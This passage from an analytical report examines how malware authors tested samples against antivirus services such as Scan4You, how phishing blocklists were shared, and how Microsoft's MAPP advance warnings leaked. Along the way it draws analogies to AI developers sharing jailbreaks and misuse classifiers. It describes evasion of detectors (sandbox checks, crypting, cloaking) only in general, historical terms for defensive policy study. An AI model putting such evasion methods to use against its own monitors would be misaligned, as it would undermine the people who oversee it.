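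The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such groups, and it flagged 3,038 as probable malware development. Antivirus products labelled 1,474 of these as malicious. Many of the others contained small programs written only to collect information about the sandbox. They checked 20 flagged groups by hand and found no mistakes, although the classifier's false positive rate in their formal test was 3.7%.

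One of their examples includes a rare direct measurement of adaptation time. A malware author submitted a malicious program, then a second version with a check that recognised the sandbox, and then a third that tuned the check. The second version shut itself down after five seconds of analysis, and the whole sequence took about fifteen minutes. The author was evading a single analysis system that reported back after every attempt, so getting past the products on a victim's computer could take much longer.

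Public testing also hurt attackers less than the sharing of samples might suggest. Symantec later detected 228 of the flagged files on customers' computers, on average 135 days after someone submitted them to the sandbox, so defenders had these files for months without acting on them. That average overstates the usual delay, because the researchers excluded files that Symantec saw before submission or within a day of it.

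Graziano and colleagues found the same neglect in cases of espionage and sabotage. They searched the sandbox's records for malware from twelve well-known campaigns, including Stuxnet, and found that it had received at least one sample from each before the campaign became public. For Regin, the gap was 44 months. The attacks were already under way when the samples arrived, so this isn't evidence that attackers were testing their malware, but it does show that a shared sample harms an attacker only if someone picks it out from millions of others.

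In more than 1,800 groups, the malware was set to contact the same internet address that its author had used to submit it, and an investigator could have followed that address. Most of this malware came from ready-made kits, so these were probably not the most careful attackers.

### Paying for a test that nobody shares

Other malware authors avoided public services. Danchev (2008) described an underground tool that combined 19 antivirus products for offline testing. Danchev noted that the idea had always been around and would keep developing, even though the popular public services had begun to share samples. Sharing therefore didn't create private testing, but it let sellers advertise that their tools didn't share samples.

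Krebs (2009), a journalist who covers computer crime, found two websites selling scans with a guarantee that no antivirus company would receive the file. A few months later, Krebs (2010) described Scan4You, which became the largest service of this kind. The service said it had switched off the reporting functions in every product it ran. It could also rescan a customer's file as often as once an hour and send an alert when any product began to detect it. A customer could therefore learn of a new signature within about an hour.

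| Service | Antivirus products | Price | What happened to the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (July 2011) | 43 | Free | VirusTotal passed it to antivirus companies |
| av-check.com (December 2009) | 22 | $1 a file or $40 a month | The operators promised to delete it |
| Scan4You (April 2010) | 30 | 15 cents a file | The operators promised not to pass it on |

Malware authors were paying for scans that VirusTotal offered free with more antivirus products, probably because they didn't want their files shared. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* says that Scan4You promoted the absence of sharing as its unique selling point. Some customers may also have paid for the alerts or for checks on their web addresses. Still, their willingness to pay for a service that didn't share files is good evidence that sharing samples hinders attackers who test their malware.

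Attackers could avoid VirusTotal's sharing for very little money. Scan4You also sold 100,000 scans a month for $30, or 0.03 cents each. Trend Micro estimated that the service could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, which is only a few dollars per customer if it had thousands of them. These prices are a lower limit on what secrecy was worth to customers, many of whom would presumably have paid more. As Krebs pointed out, anyone could buy a licence for each antivirus product and sell access to the collection.

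Scan4You's customers also had to trust its criminal operators to keep their tests private. They couldn't check this, and the tests weren't fully private. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that the operators had switched off reports about files, but checks on web addresses still went to Trend Micro's servers, where part of the detector ran. The company watched those checks from 2012. Malware authors usually looked up their addresses just before starting a campaign, so in many cases Trend Micro could block new malicious domains before the attackers used them.

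Private scans were probably less reliable too. VirusTotal warned in 2016 that some additional features of antivirus products may not work in its scanning environment. The same must have applied to products that Scan4You had cut off from their makers. A file that passed a Scan4You scan could still be detected on a victim's computer, where lookups and behaviour monitoring were active.

In May 2018, a jury in Virginia convicted Ruslans Bondars, one of Scan4You's two operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes how customers used the service. One tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another built Scan4You into Citadel, a kit for making malware that infected over 11 million computers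 and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. These figures don't measure how much of the harm depended on testing, since some of the malware would surely have worked without it.

Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after the arrests of Bondars and a partner. Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only large competitor left, but saw no significant growth there. It concluded that most had stopped using public services of this type. Trend Micro could see only the web addresses that such services checked, so it couldn't tell whether the customers had given up testing or set up their own scanners.

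The market survived in any case. On 27 May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest services of its kind. They also took down three sites that sold crypting, which disguises malware so that antivirus products don't recognise it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. The FBI linked one of the crypting sites to the Ryuk ransomware group and to at least 37 other investigations.

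AVCheck's customers lost their anonymity as well as the service. According to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*, police exploited the administrators' mistakes to get in and seized a database of usernames, email addresses and payment details. Attackers who use a service like AVCheck to keep samples from antivirus companies may therefore be identified by police, though this can take many years.

VirusTotal can require users to submit a sample for every verdict because it runs the scans on its own computers. An AI developer could set similar terms if it let partners query a shared misuse classifier on its servers without giving them a copy.

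### Copied detections

VirusTotal's exchange of samples and verdicts also let antivirus companies see what their competitors detected, and independent tests made them look bad if they missed a file that others flagged. Some responded by adding detections for files they hadn't properly examined.

A German computer magazine demonstrated this in 2009. It created a harmless file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products were flagging it. *On the way to better testing* reports that Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with 20 harmless files. Kaspersky added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files.

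The results varied between products. ESET (2010), a competitor whose product had flagged none of the files, noted that several other products had flagged only one or two. Kaspersky acknowledged that some products might have judged the files suspicious independently, through overcautious general rules. The ten files that Kaspersky hadn't labelled should have shown how often that happened, but it published no figures for them. Still, independent caution is unlikely to explain why more than 20 products flagged the same harmless file, and Kaspersky admitted that its own detections sometimes followed other companies' too. Panda Security, another competitor, called the problem industry-wide.

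Companies that copy one another can also be manipulated. Schneier reports in *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* that two former employees accused Kaspersky of inserting malicious code into copies of common programs and sending them anonymously to VirusTotal, so that competitors would start deleting the genuine programs from customers' computers. Kaspersky, quoted in Security Affairs, instead described a coordinated attack by an unknown third party that caused false positives on legitimate software such as the Steam games client. In both accounts, someone fed doctored files to the industry, and antivirus products then blocked harmless ones.

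The Kaspersky experiment is evidence of shared false positives, but weaker evidence of shared misses, which matter more for the reuse of evasions. Copying one detection fills a gap without opening another. The danger comes from companies that do little detection work of their own, because an attacker who gets past their sources gets past them too. Such companies seem to have existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* reports a claim by Trend Micro's Genes that certain smaller firms used VirusTotal's data in place of their own signatures. Genes had an interest in making this claim, because Trend Micro was one of the companies whose detections those firms were taking.

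VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) reminded antivirus makers not to copy others' signatures without examining the files themselves. It also introduced a requirement that companies receiving antivirus results through VirusTotal's automated service contribute a working scanner of their own.

AI developers that train on one another's jailbreaks could spread a wrong label, just as they could spread a decoy. The error would be hard to notice because every company that checked with the others would find that they had the same label.

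### Learned detectors and the current state

The 2016 rules particularly hurt newer firms that sold learned malware classifiers and advertised them as a replacement for signatures. Softpedia reported that many of these products had relied on VirusTotal to confirm their detections, while the firms publicly disparaged the older companies whose verdicts they were using. A learned detector that relies on signatures in this way is less independent of them than it appears.

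Learned detectors have an advantage over signatures when most files appear only once, but a weakness in a learned detector can let through many more malicious programs than a gap in a signature list. Someone who gets one malicious program past its signature normally has to start again with the next. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported a single method for getting malicious programs past the learned detector sold by Cylance. It worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

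The researchers had been able to study a copy of the product. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal, but said within days that it had fixed the part of the detector that ran on its own servers and that an update for customers' computers would follow. As the order of the repairs illustrates, keeping a detector on the vendor's servers also lets the vendor replace it everywhere at once.

Signatures alone still do poorly against polymorphic malware. *Adaptive Detection of Polymorphic Malware* (Swami, Singh and colleagues, November 2025) tested eight ways of varying malware's appearance or behaviour, using 11 variants of each, 88 in all, with the harmful functions removed. Commercial antivirus products detected 34% of the variants on average, even though the researchers counted a success if any one product raised an alarm. The researchers' own rules detected 74%, and monitoring the computer's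 behaviour detected 76%. At least one of the three methods caught about 92%.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. The variants did nothing harmful, so an antivirus product that ignored them was arguably right. The researchers also developed their rules using patterns from their own variants, an advantage no defender has against a new attacker. Their false positive rates of 3 to 4% come from tests on only about 200 harmless programs and some simulated network traffic. Some published rates for behaviour monitoring and for the combined methods, such as 60% and 95%, are impossible as shares of 11 variants.

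The gain from combining methods is more believable than the exact figures. If the three methods had missed variants independently, together they would have missed about 0.66 × 0.26 × 0.24, or 4%. The reported figure was about 8%, so their misses overlapped somewhat, but far less than if all three relied on the same evidence. An attacker can cheaply test a file against antivirus products, as Scan4You's customers did, but the file must still get past a monitor that checks its behavior when it runs.

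## Phishing blocklists kept private or shared

Antivirus makers couldn't stop attackers from getting their detectors, but companies that fight phishing could decide who saw their lists of phishing sites. Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or bank details, usually with an email that links to a fake copy of a bank's website. In 2007, some lists of these fake sites were public, while others belonged to companies that refused to share them with competitors. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge obtained several of the lists and tracked sites that one company knew about and another didn't.

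### From first report to removal

In those years, phishers usually put their fake pages on other people's computers. Clayton (2009) reports in *Searching for evil, and what we find* that 76% of phishing sites in January 2008 were on hacked machines and 17% were on free web hosting. Specialist gangs ran most of the rest.

Once the phishing emails go out, recipients, banks and spam filters report the link, and someone checks whether the page is fake. If it is, the address goes on a blocklist, a list of addresses that software blocks or warns about. All major browsers have one built in. The main weakness of these lists, according to the 2019 study *PhishFarm*, is that they generally can't block a site until the operator has verified it.

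Meanwhile, the bank asks whoever hosts the page to remove it. If the phisher registered a web domain for the attack, the bank asks the registrar to suspend it. Most banks hire a take-down company to do this. Removal protects everyone, including people whose software doesn't use the blocklist.

PhishTank, a public list that started in 2006, relied on volunteers to submit suspicious addresses and vote on one another's submissions. It passed an address on to blocking software only after enough volunteers had voted (Virus Bulletin, *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?*, 2008). *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared PhishTank with one company's private list. Together the two lists contained 11,315 ordinary phishing sites, about half of which were on both. The company alone had 3,019 and PhishTank alone had 2,585. The voting took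 46 hours on average, with a median of 15, whereas the company's employees verified sites immediately.

Phishers could vote too, and Moore and Clayton pointed out that they could build up a good record by voting correctly against competitors' sites, then vote to clear their own sites. They raised this as a possibility and had not caught anyone doing it. The danger comes from letting outsiders change a list, so it doesn't apply to a list that outsiders can only read.

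### What two companies missed

Moore's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks*, studied two anonymous take-down companies, A and B, which gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other. Moore combined these lists with PhishTank's to find fake sites that a bank's own take-down company had missed, and measured how long each site stayed online. The data covered attacks that began between October and December 2007.

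| | Company A (53 client banks) | Company B (66 client banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sites impersonating its clients | 7,106 | 2,178 |
| Sites the company never learned of | 2,219 (31%) | 115 (5%) |
| Sites it learned of after someone else did | 2,225 (31%) | 80 (4%) |
| Average life of sites that only the company knew about | 13 hours | 16 hours |
| Average life of sites it learned of late | 51 hours | 31 hours |
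| Average life of sites it never learned of | 112 hours | 43 hours |

A few very long-lived sites pulled these averages up. Half the sites that only A knew about were already gone when the researchers first checked. Of all the sites A knew about, 3.2% lasted more than a week, compared with 12.5% of those it never learned of.

The gap between 13 and 112 hours probably overstates what sharing would have achieved. If A removed a site within an hour, nobody else had much chance to find it, so the sites that only A knew about include a disproportionate number that were easy to remove. The 395 sites that A found first and others found later are a fairer comparison. They lasted 39 hours on average, and probably include too many sites that were hard to remove. Even so, the sites that A never learned of lasted nearly three times as long.

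*The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) extended the study to six months of data. A summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, titled *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, reports that phishing sites lasted about five days longer if the bank's take-down company never learned of them, and two days longer if it learned of them late.

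Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”?*, added up the hours fake sites spent online over those six months. The total for A's clients was about 1,005,000 hours, which Clayton estimated sharing would have cut to 418,000. For B's clients, he estimated a fall from 78,000 to 61,000. In a rough version of the break-even calculation from the invented example of five AI developers, phishers would have had to put up about 2.4 times as many sites against A's clients to cancel out the gain from sharing, but only about 1.3 times as many against B's.

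### The estimated cost

The researchers also turned the hours into money. Some phishing sites had left their visitor statistics open, and from these Moore and Clayton estimated that a site caught 8.5 victims before anyone detected it and another 8.5 for each day it stayed online. For a site that lasts *L* hours, this gives:

*victims* = 8.5 + 8.5 × *L* / 24

The sites impersonating A's clients lasted 57.4 hours on average, long enough to claim about 29 victims each. At $572 per victim, the research firm Gartner's estimate of the average loss, the 7,106 sites put $117 million at risk in three months. Moore attributed $62 million of this to the lack of sharing, with $44 million from sites A never learned of and $18 million from sites it learned of late. The same calculation for B's clients put $20 million at risk, only $0.8 million of it due to the lack of sharing.

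Over six months, the estimate for A's clients came to $163 million. Doubling that gives the $326 million a year that the blog reports.

The dollar figures are much less reliable than the hours. Clayton called a similar calculation "complete hand-waving". The phishing losses quoted at the time came from scaling up telephone interviews, and Gartner's figure included lottery fraud. For comparison, Clayton put the 2008 losses of all UK banks at £53 million. The formula also assumes that a site catches as many people on its tenth day as on its second, although the visitor statistics showed responses falling after the second day. This inflates the cost of the longest-lived sites, which are the ones that sharing would have helped to remove.

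### A gang that attacked many banks at once

The rock-phish gang, which sent about half of all phishing emails, provides better evidence that the companies' knowledge mattered. Each of its domains carried fake pages for up to 25 banks, so suspending one domain stopped its attacks on all those banks. A and B tracked these domains constantly but tried to remove them only when the gang was attacking their own clients.

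On days when the gang attacked clients of A, B or both, its new domains lasted between 41 and 48 hours on average. On the 30 days when it attacked neither company's clients, they averaged 141 hours. Because the gang and its methods were largely the same, this comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing ordinary sites. But most of the 30 days fell in December, so slower work over the holidays may explain part of the difference.

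The problem may also have been a lack of effort rather than a lack of information. A and B had the information but didn't act on it because nobody was paying them to. Moore suggests that the companies working for the other banks didn't know about many of the domains, in which case a shared list would have helped. If they knew but were slower to act, it would have helped much less.

### Why the companies refused

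Company B had little to gain from an exchange and would have given a competitor far more than it got back. Its list was already more complete than A's, and its clients were mostly smaller banks that phishers seldom attacked. Take-down companies also competed on how many sites they knew about, so a company with a good list had a commercial reason to keep it private.

Eric Olson, a vice president of the security company Cyveillance, objected to the proposal in a comment on the researchers' blog post. He argued that finding phishing sites takes heavy investment, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker competitors would move their staff and money to other products, leaving banks to rely on the least competent companies. Moore had argued that most companies would earn more by sharing, because they would learn of more sites they could charge to remove. He also thought banks could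 require sharing in their contracts.

Moore tried to persuade the companies to share but failed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. Olson's prediction therefore went untested too.

Olson objected for commercial reasons, not because phishers might learn from the exchange. Phishers had little to learn from it, since each entry was the address of a page they had put up themselves, and they would soon find out when the page disappeared. An AI developer that finds most new jailbreaks before its competitors would be in much the same commercial position as B, but the information it shared would be far more useful to an attacker than a web address.

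### Whether a public list helps other criminals

A public list of phishing sites could also help criminals by showing them which websites are easy to break into. Most of the addresses on PhishTank pointed to hacked websites.

Moore and Clayton examined this risk in 2009 and summarized their study in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evil Searching*. They counted a website as compromised again if a new phishing page appeared on it at least a week after the first. In 83% of these cases the new page was in a different directory, which suggests that a different attacker had broken in. About 9% of hacked sites were compromised again within four weeks, and 19% within 24 weeks.

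To find out how attackers chose their targets, the researchers used visitor statistics from 2,486 phishing sites, collected between June 2007 and March 2008. These included the search terms that had brought people to each site. On 204 of the sites, someone had searched for software with known flaws, existing phishing pages or tools left by earlier attackers. In 25 cases, the researchers had daily records covering the period before a second break-in. The search came on the same day as the break-in in 20 of these cases, earlier in four and later in one. Among sites with such searches, 48% were compromised again within 24 weeks, compared with 29% of the other sites in the sample.

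Attackers did look for websites that others had already hacked, but the comparison between lists suggests that PhishTank wasn't helping them much. Websites on it were compromised again slightly less often than websites known only from private lists. The researchers' explanation is that publication helps get insecure websites fixed, and that this outweighs the help it gives to attackers. A follow-up paper, *The Impact of Public Information on Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2011), again found fewer repeat break-ins among publicly listed sites and concluded that disclosing incidents can help defenders if the disclosure is well designed.

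This is reasonable evidence that the public list did no great harm, but weaker evidence that it did any good. Nobody assigned websites to the public or private lists at random. Volunteers may have been more likely to report pages from the largest email campaigns, and the owners of those websites would have received more complaints whether or not PhishTank listed them. The private lists may also have contained more websites whose hosts ignored complaints. Repeat break-ins count only if someone finds the second phishing page, and every list missed many pages. Attackers may have ignored PhishTank because a search engine gave them more targets with less work.

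The benefit may also be smaller now. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* reports that in recent years criminals themselves registered about three quarters of all phishing domains, so those domains have no innocent owner who might see a public listing and fix the problem.

### Finding out that one is listed

Attackers made more use of spam blocklists, which list the network addresses of computers that send spam. When an email arrives, the receiving server can look up the sending computer's address and reject the message if the address is on the list. Many servers need access to the list, so it is hard to keep spammers from consulting it too.

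In *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence*, Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon (2006) monitored lookups at a copy of a well-known spam blocklist for 45 days. They were looking for signs of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, and found that bots were looking up the addresses of other bots. In slides on the same work, Dagon and colleagues give the likely motive, which is that botnet operators charged more for bots they advertised as "clean", meaning not on any blocklist. They also quote Steve Linford, head of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, who said in 2004 that owners sold blocklisted botnets to people who used them to knock websites offline.

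For these operators, a lookup did the same job as the alerts Scan4You sold to malware authors. They learned when to replace a bot or sell it for another purpose, but not what had exposed it, so the replacement could be listed for the same reason. They still had to keep finding new computers to hijack as their bots were listed.

The lookups also exposed the operators. An ordinary mail server looks up computers that send it email, so a computer that checks one hijacked machine after another looks suspicious. Ramachandran and colleagues proposed using this pattern to detect bots early. The method works only if defenders can see the lookups, which they can't if an attacker downloads the whole list and searches it privately.

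### Learning how to avoid a listing

A spam filter's rules describe what the filter looks for, so they should help attackers more than a list of addresses would. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, publishes all its rules. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows one rule, which looked for a formatting quirk, through a collection of email received between January 2004 and May 2005. The rule matched about 17% of the spam and none of the legitimate email.

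The rule became public in May 2004, and SpamAssassin included it in a release that September. If spammers had been watching the project's code, the rule should have begun to fail in May or June. Instead, it stayed about as effective for four months, then slowly became less effective after the release. A year after publication, it still caught a good portion of spam.

The article suggests that many spammers may have been unable to remove the quirk even if they knew about it, because they seem to have used pirated copies of mailing software and couldn't easily get updates. It also suggests that they may have cared much more about getting past the filters of large providers such as AOL. That focus on large providers would not protect a detector that guards a major target. This rule was picked to show that very successful rules can last, so it isn't evidence of how long a typical public rule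 lasted.

Pu and Webb ran a broader record, three years of spam, through SpamAssassin's public tests and tracked how often each test matched. Some spamming tricks disappeared, while others persisted despite the tests for them. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis in *Spam Construction Trends* with 169,274 spam messages collected over five years.

The tricks that persisted show that publishing a test doesn't always make spammers drop what it detects. Spammers may have dropped the other tricks because they read the tests, noticed that their messages weren't getting through, or just changed their software. All the tests were public, so there are no secret ones to show how quickly the same tricks would have disappeared without publication.

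The rock-phish gang adapted to removals without needing to read anyone's blocklist, because it could see when a machine had stopped working. Moore and Clayton found that in the spring of 2007, the number of hijacked machines the gang added each day closely followed the number that defenders removed, with a correlation of 0.74. They took this as a sign that the gang replaced machines automatically.

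The gang was also trying a new method, moving each domain rapidly from one small group of hijacked machines to another. This made removing individual machines impractical, so defenders had to get the domain suspended. Domains using this method lasted 196 hours on average that spring, compared with 62 hours for ordinary phishing sites. Clayton dates the method's first appearance to February 2007 and says that the gang used nothing else from July 2008. The full switch therefore took about 17 months, although the method had worked from the start. By January 2008, the domains' average life had fallen to 96 hours, so defenders seem to have adapted as well.

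A phisher can also learn how to avoid a blocklist by putting up several versions of a page and checking which ones get listed. Each attempt uses up a web address and may take hours, so this is slower and more expensive than testing a file on Scan4You. PhishFarm describes cloaking, which phishers use to avoid or delay a listing by showing the fake page to victims and something harmless to anyone checking the site. Cloaking interferes with the checks that come before a listing, so keeping the list secret would not prevent it.

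### Hours instead of days

Sharing probably has to be faster now than it was in 2007. Netcraft's *DMCA vs. Technical Disruption* reports that 95% of visits to phishing sites come within 20 hours of detection, while hosting companies often take 48 to 72 hours to act on a legal notice. When company A learned of a site late, it did so an average of 41 hours after the first report. If the 95% figure is right, a warning that late would prevent very little harm today. However, Netcraft sells faster ways of removing sites, and its figure may partly reflect successful blocking, since people stop visiting a site once their browsers warn them about it.

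Faster sharing does not help against phishing sites that no defender has confirmed. *PhishTime*, a 2020 study of browser blocklists, notes that sites designed to evade the lists were becoming more common, and cites evidence that they caused most of the real-world harm. To help one another against these sites, companies would have to share how they recognise them, and phishers would learn much more from that than from a list of addresses.

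## Advance warnings to security vendors, and leaks from them

Since 2008, Microsoft has given security companies details of unfixed flaws in its software through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). These details would help an attacker far more than a list of web addresses would. The companies use them to write signatures. MAPP is the closest precedent in computer security for sharing dangerous material inside a trusted group. Microsoft has expelled one member after a leak and has investigated whether there was a second leak.

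### What members receive

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday a month, known as Patch Tuesday. A patch protects the customers who install it, but it also lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the software before and after. *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (Burt, 2012) quotes Microsoft manager Maarten Van Horenbeeck as saying that the company started MAPP because more people were taking its patches apart. Security vendors were also taking them apart to write signatures, and had to race the attackers.

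Members get a technical description of each flaw, the steps for recognising a file or network message that would trigger it, and the traces an attack leaves on a computer. Microsoft sometimes adds proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw without doing further harm. A vendor can use this material to write a rule that detects attacks on the flaw in general, rather than one known exploit, but an attacker could also use it to write an exploit.

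Microsoft (2009) reported that the programme had 47 members after its first year. Sourcefire, which then developed Snort, had needed about eight hours to take a patch apart, write test code and build a detection, but with MAPP it needed about two. Because Sourcefire could do this work before the patch came out, its customers could have a signature about eight hours earlier than before. These figures are one vendor's estimate in Microsoft's own press release, but the size of the gain is plausible.

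The Microsoft rules in force in July 2026 require members to sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell no attack tools and write their own signatures rather than take them from another company. Writing their own makes it harder for attackers to reuse one evasion against several members, and it limits the kind of copying that spread Kaspersky's false detections. But all the members start from the same description of a flaw, so if it leaves out one way of triggering the flaw, many members' signatures could miss attacks that use that method.

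### The leak of 2012

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the part of Windows that lets people control a computer remotely. Two days later, code that could crash unpatched computers was public. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) said the code appeared to match what the company had given MAPP members.

Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw, had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws and passes them on to the software's maker. Dark Reading's *Microsoft slams Windows exploit code disclosure* quotes his reasons for thinking that the leak happened later in this chain. The program dated from November 2011 and contained a label referring to Microsoft's security response centre. The label showed that the code had passed through Microsoft, but not who received it next.

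*MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced in May that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft wouldn't explain how it had identified DPTech or what the company had done. The breach is therefore Microsoft's finding, and outsiders don't know whether DPTech published the code, gave it to someone who did, or failed to protect it.

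According to Microsoft's statement, the code became public two days after the patch. Attackers could already study the patch by then, so the leak saved them some work but gave them no new target. Some reports, including Burt's, say the leak came before the patch, which would have been much worse. Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a computer, and at the time of the leak it had seen no attacks using the flaw. Someone may have had the code privately before the patch, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it.

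### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

The second case involved SharePoint, software that organisations run on their own servers to store and share documents. The suspicion of a leak is based almost entirely on the order of events.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin and wins $100,000 |
| 24 June, 3 July, 7 July | Microsoft notifies MAPP members |
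| 7 July | First known attempts to exploit the flaw |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | One group begins to deploy ransomware through the flaws |
| 19 July | Microsoft publicly warns of active attacks |

The date of the first attempts is well supported. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates them to 7 July and names three groups based in China, two of which it calls state actors. The security company Check Point also saw its first attempts that day, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. The attackers therefore knew about the flaw before the patch could have revealed it.

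The attackers could have learned of the flaw in several ways. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Reuters that "the likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the exploits, and he called it reasonable speculation that the member was a company in China (*Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack*, Business Day, 2025). Childs knew the flaw's history well, but he wasn't neutral, because his employer had run the contest and had also held the details since May. The attackers might also have stolen the details from anyone who had them, or found the flaw themselves after the contest drew attention to SharePoint.

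Even if a member leaked the details, the leak wouldn't explain all of the damage. The attacks became widespread only after the patch was out, when anyone could study it and find that it didn't fully work. People had also begun to publish technical details. A leak could have given a few groups a head start of a day or more, but the widespread attacks might have happened without it.

In August 2025, Microsoft told Reuters that it had cut back some Chinese companies' access to its early warning program, MAPP, but it wouldn't give the status of its investigation into a possible leak (Satter, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*). Beijing denied any involvement in the hacking. Microsoft would have had good reason to restrict access even if it only feared a leak, though some commentators took the restrictions as confirmation of one. Microsoft has not publicly named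 the source of any leak. A policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2025) mentions another unconfirmed case, in which Microsoft reportedly suspected that a Chinese group had used MAPP to learn of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software.

Sourcefire's figures allow a crude comparison of MAPP's benefit with the possible harm from leaks. If advance details give customers a signature eight hours sooner, a leak that lets attackers start a day before the patch cancels out the time saved on three flaws. Microsoft fixes dozens of flaws in a typical month, so by this count leaks would have to be very common before MAPP did more harm than good. But some of these hours are more dangerous than others. In 2009 few attackers would have had a working exploit within eight hours of a patch, whereas whoever attacked SharePoint on 7 July already had one and chose an important target.

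AI has since changed both the benefit of early warnings and the harm from leaks. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* reported that an attacker can now turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours, while 38% of critical exposures from Patch Tuesday remain unpatched for more than five days. A signature that is ready when the patch comes out is therefore worth more than it was in 2009. A leak before the patch is as harmful as it was then, but a leak just after the patch, like the one in 2012, probably matters less, because attackers could soon produce the same code themselves.

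### Open and restricted disclosure compared

Two incidents can't show whether restricting information slows attackers in general. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham studied that question using records of attacks on many software flaws. They compared flaws whose details became public immediately with flaws that the finder first reported through a channel that gave the software's maker time to respond.

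An early version of their work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), used intrusion detection alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. The researchers treated attacks like a new product spreading through a market, and estimated how soon attacks on a flaw began to spread, what share of the clients they eventually reached, and how many attacks there were. Immediate disclosure made attacks start spreading sooner and slightly increased the share of clients affected, but slightly reduced the total number of attacks.

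The later version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), again found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. Full disclosure also raised the risk of a first attack after someone reported the flaw. Unlike the earlier version, the paper found no effect on the total number of attacks, only that they came earlier. Disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws were reported at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders.

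Earlier attacks are worse for defenders even if the total number stays the same, because fewer customers have installed the patch. The results therefore support withholding details for a while, but they don't suggest that publishing a flaw causes many attacks that would never have happened otherwise.

Measuring attacks by alerts misses any that happened before there was a rule to match them. Vendors can write rules sooner for a flaw whose details are public, so unless the comparison fully accounts for when each signature became available, some of the apparent acceleration could be defenders noticing attacks earlier. The finders also did not choose a disclosure channel at random, so the flaws published immediately may differ in kind from the rest.

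A companion study covers a case closer to MAPP. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), Ransbotham, Mitra and Jon Ramsey examined flaws that had come through programmes like the Zero Day Initiative, which buy flaws from researchers. Such programmes can protect their own customers before a patch exists, and critics worried that this protection would leak information to attackers. In two years of alerts, these flaws were less likely to be attacked than others, and the attacks on them were fewer and spread less. Any leaks were not bad enough to cancel the benefit. However, the difference may partly reflect which flaws the buyers preferred, such as ones that others were unlikely to find.

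### What APT1 did after its exposure

In February 2013, the US security company Mandiant published everything at once in its report *APT1*, which described a group that had stolen data from at least 141 organisations and identified it as a unit of the Chinese army. Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with the report, including the group's web domains, the fingerprints of its malicious files and the certificates it used to encrypt its traffic. The company acknowledged that publication would shorten the useful life of some of these indicators and make the group harder to follow, but judged that exposing the group was worth it.

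Three months later, at the request of the New York Times, Mandiant examined what had happened. According to *Hackers From China Resume Attacks on U.S. Targets* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2013), the group had stopped its attacks after the report and removed its tools from the organisations it had broken into. It then gradually returned, attacking many of the same victims from new servers. By May, it was working at 60 to 70% of its earlier level.

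So a well-funded group needed about three months to rebuild most of its operation after it was exposed. It adapted quickly where that was easy, by moving to new servers, but went back to many of its old tools. This fits the pattern in the intrusion detection rules, where addresses went out of date much faster than descriptions of how an attack works.

Publication may not have caused the whole pause. The report came out shortly after the Chinese New Year holiday, and it set off a diplomatic dispute that could have led the group's superiors to order a halt. Mandiant could also see only part of what the group did, and operations that no longer resembled the ones it had described would have been hardest to detect. No similar group had its indicators shared privately, so it's impossible to tell whether private sharing would have disrupted APT1 more. If defenders had shared the indicators privately,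 the group might have kept using servers that some victims had already blocked, but far fewer victims would have known to block them.

### Swire's model

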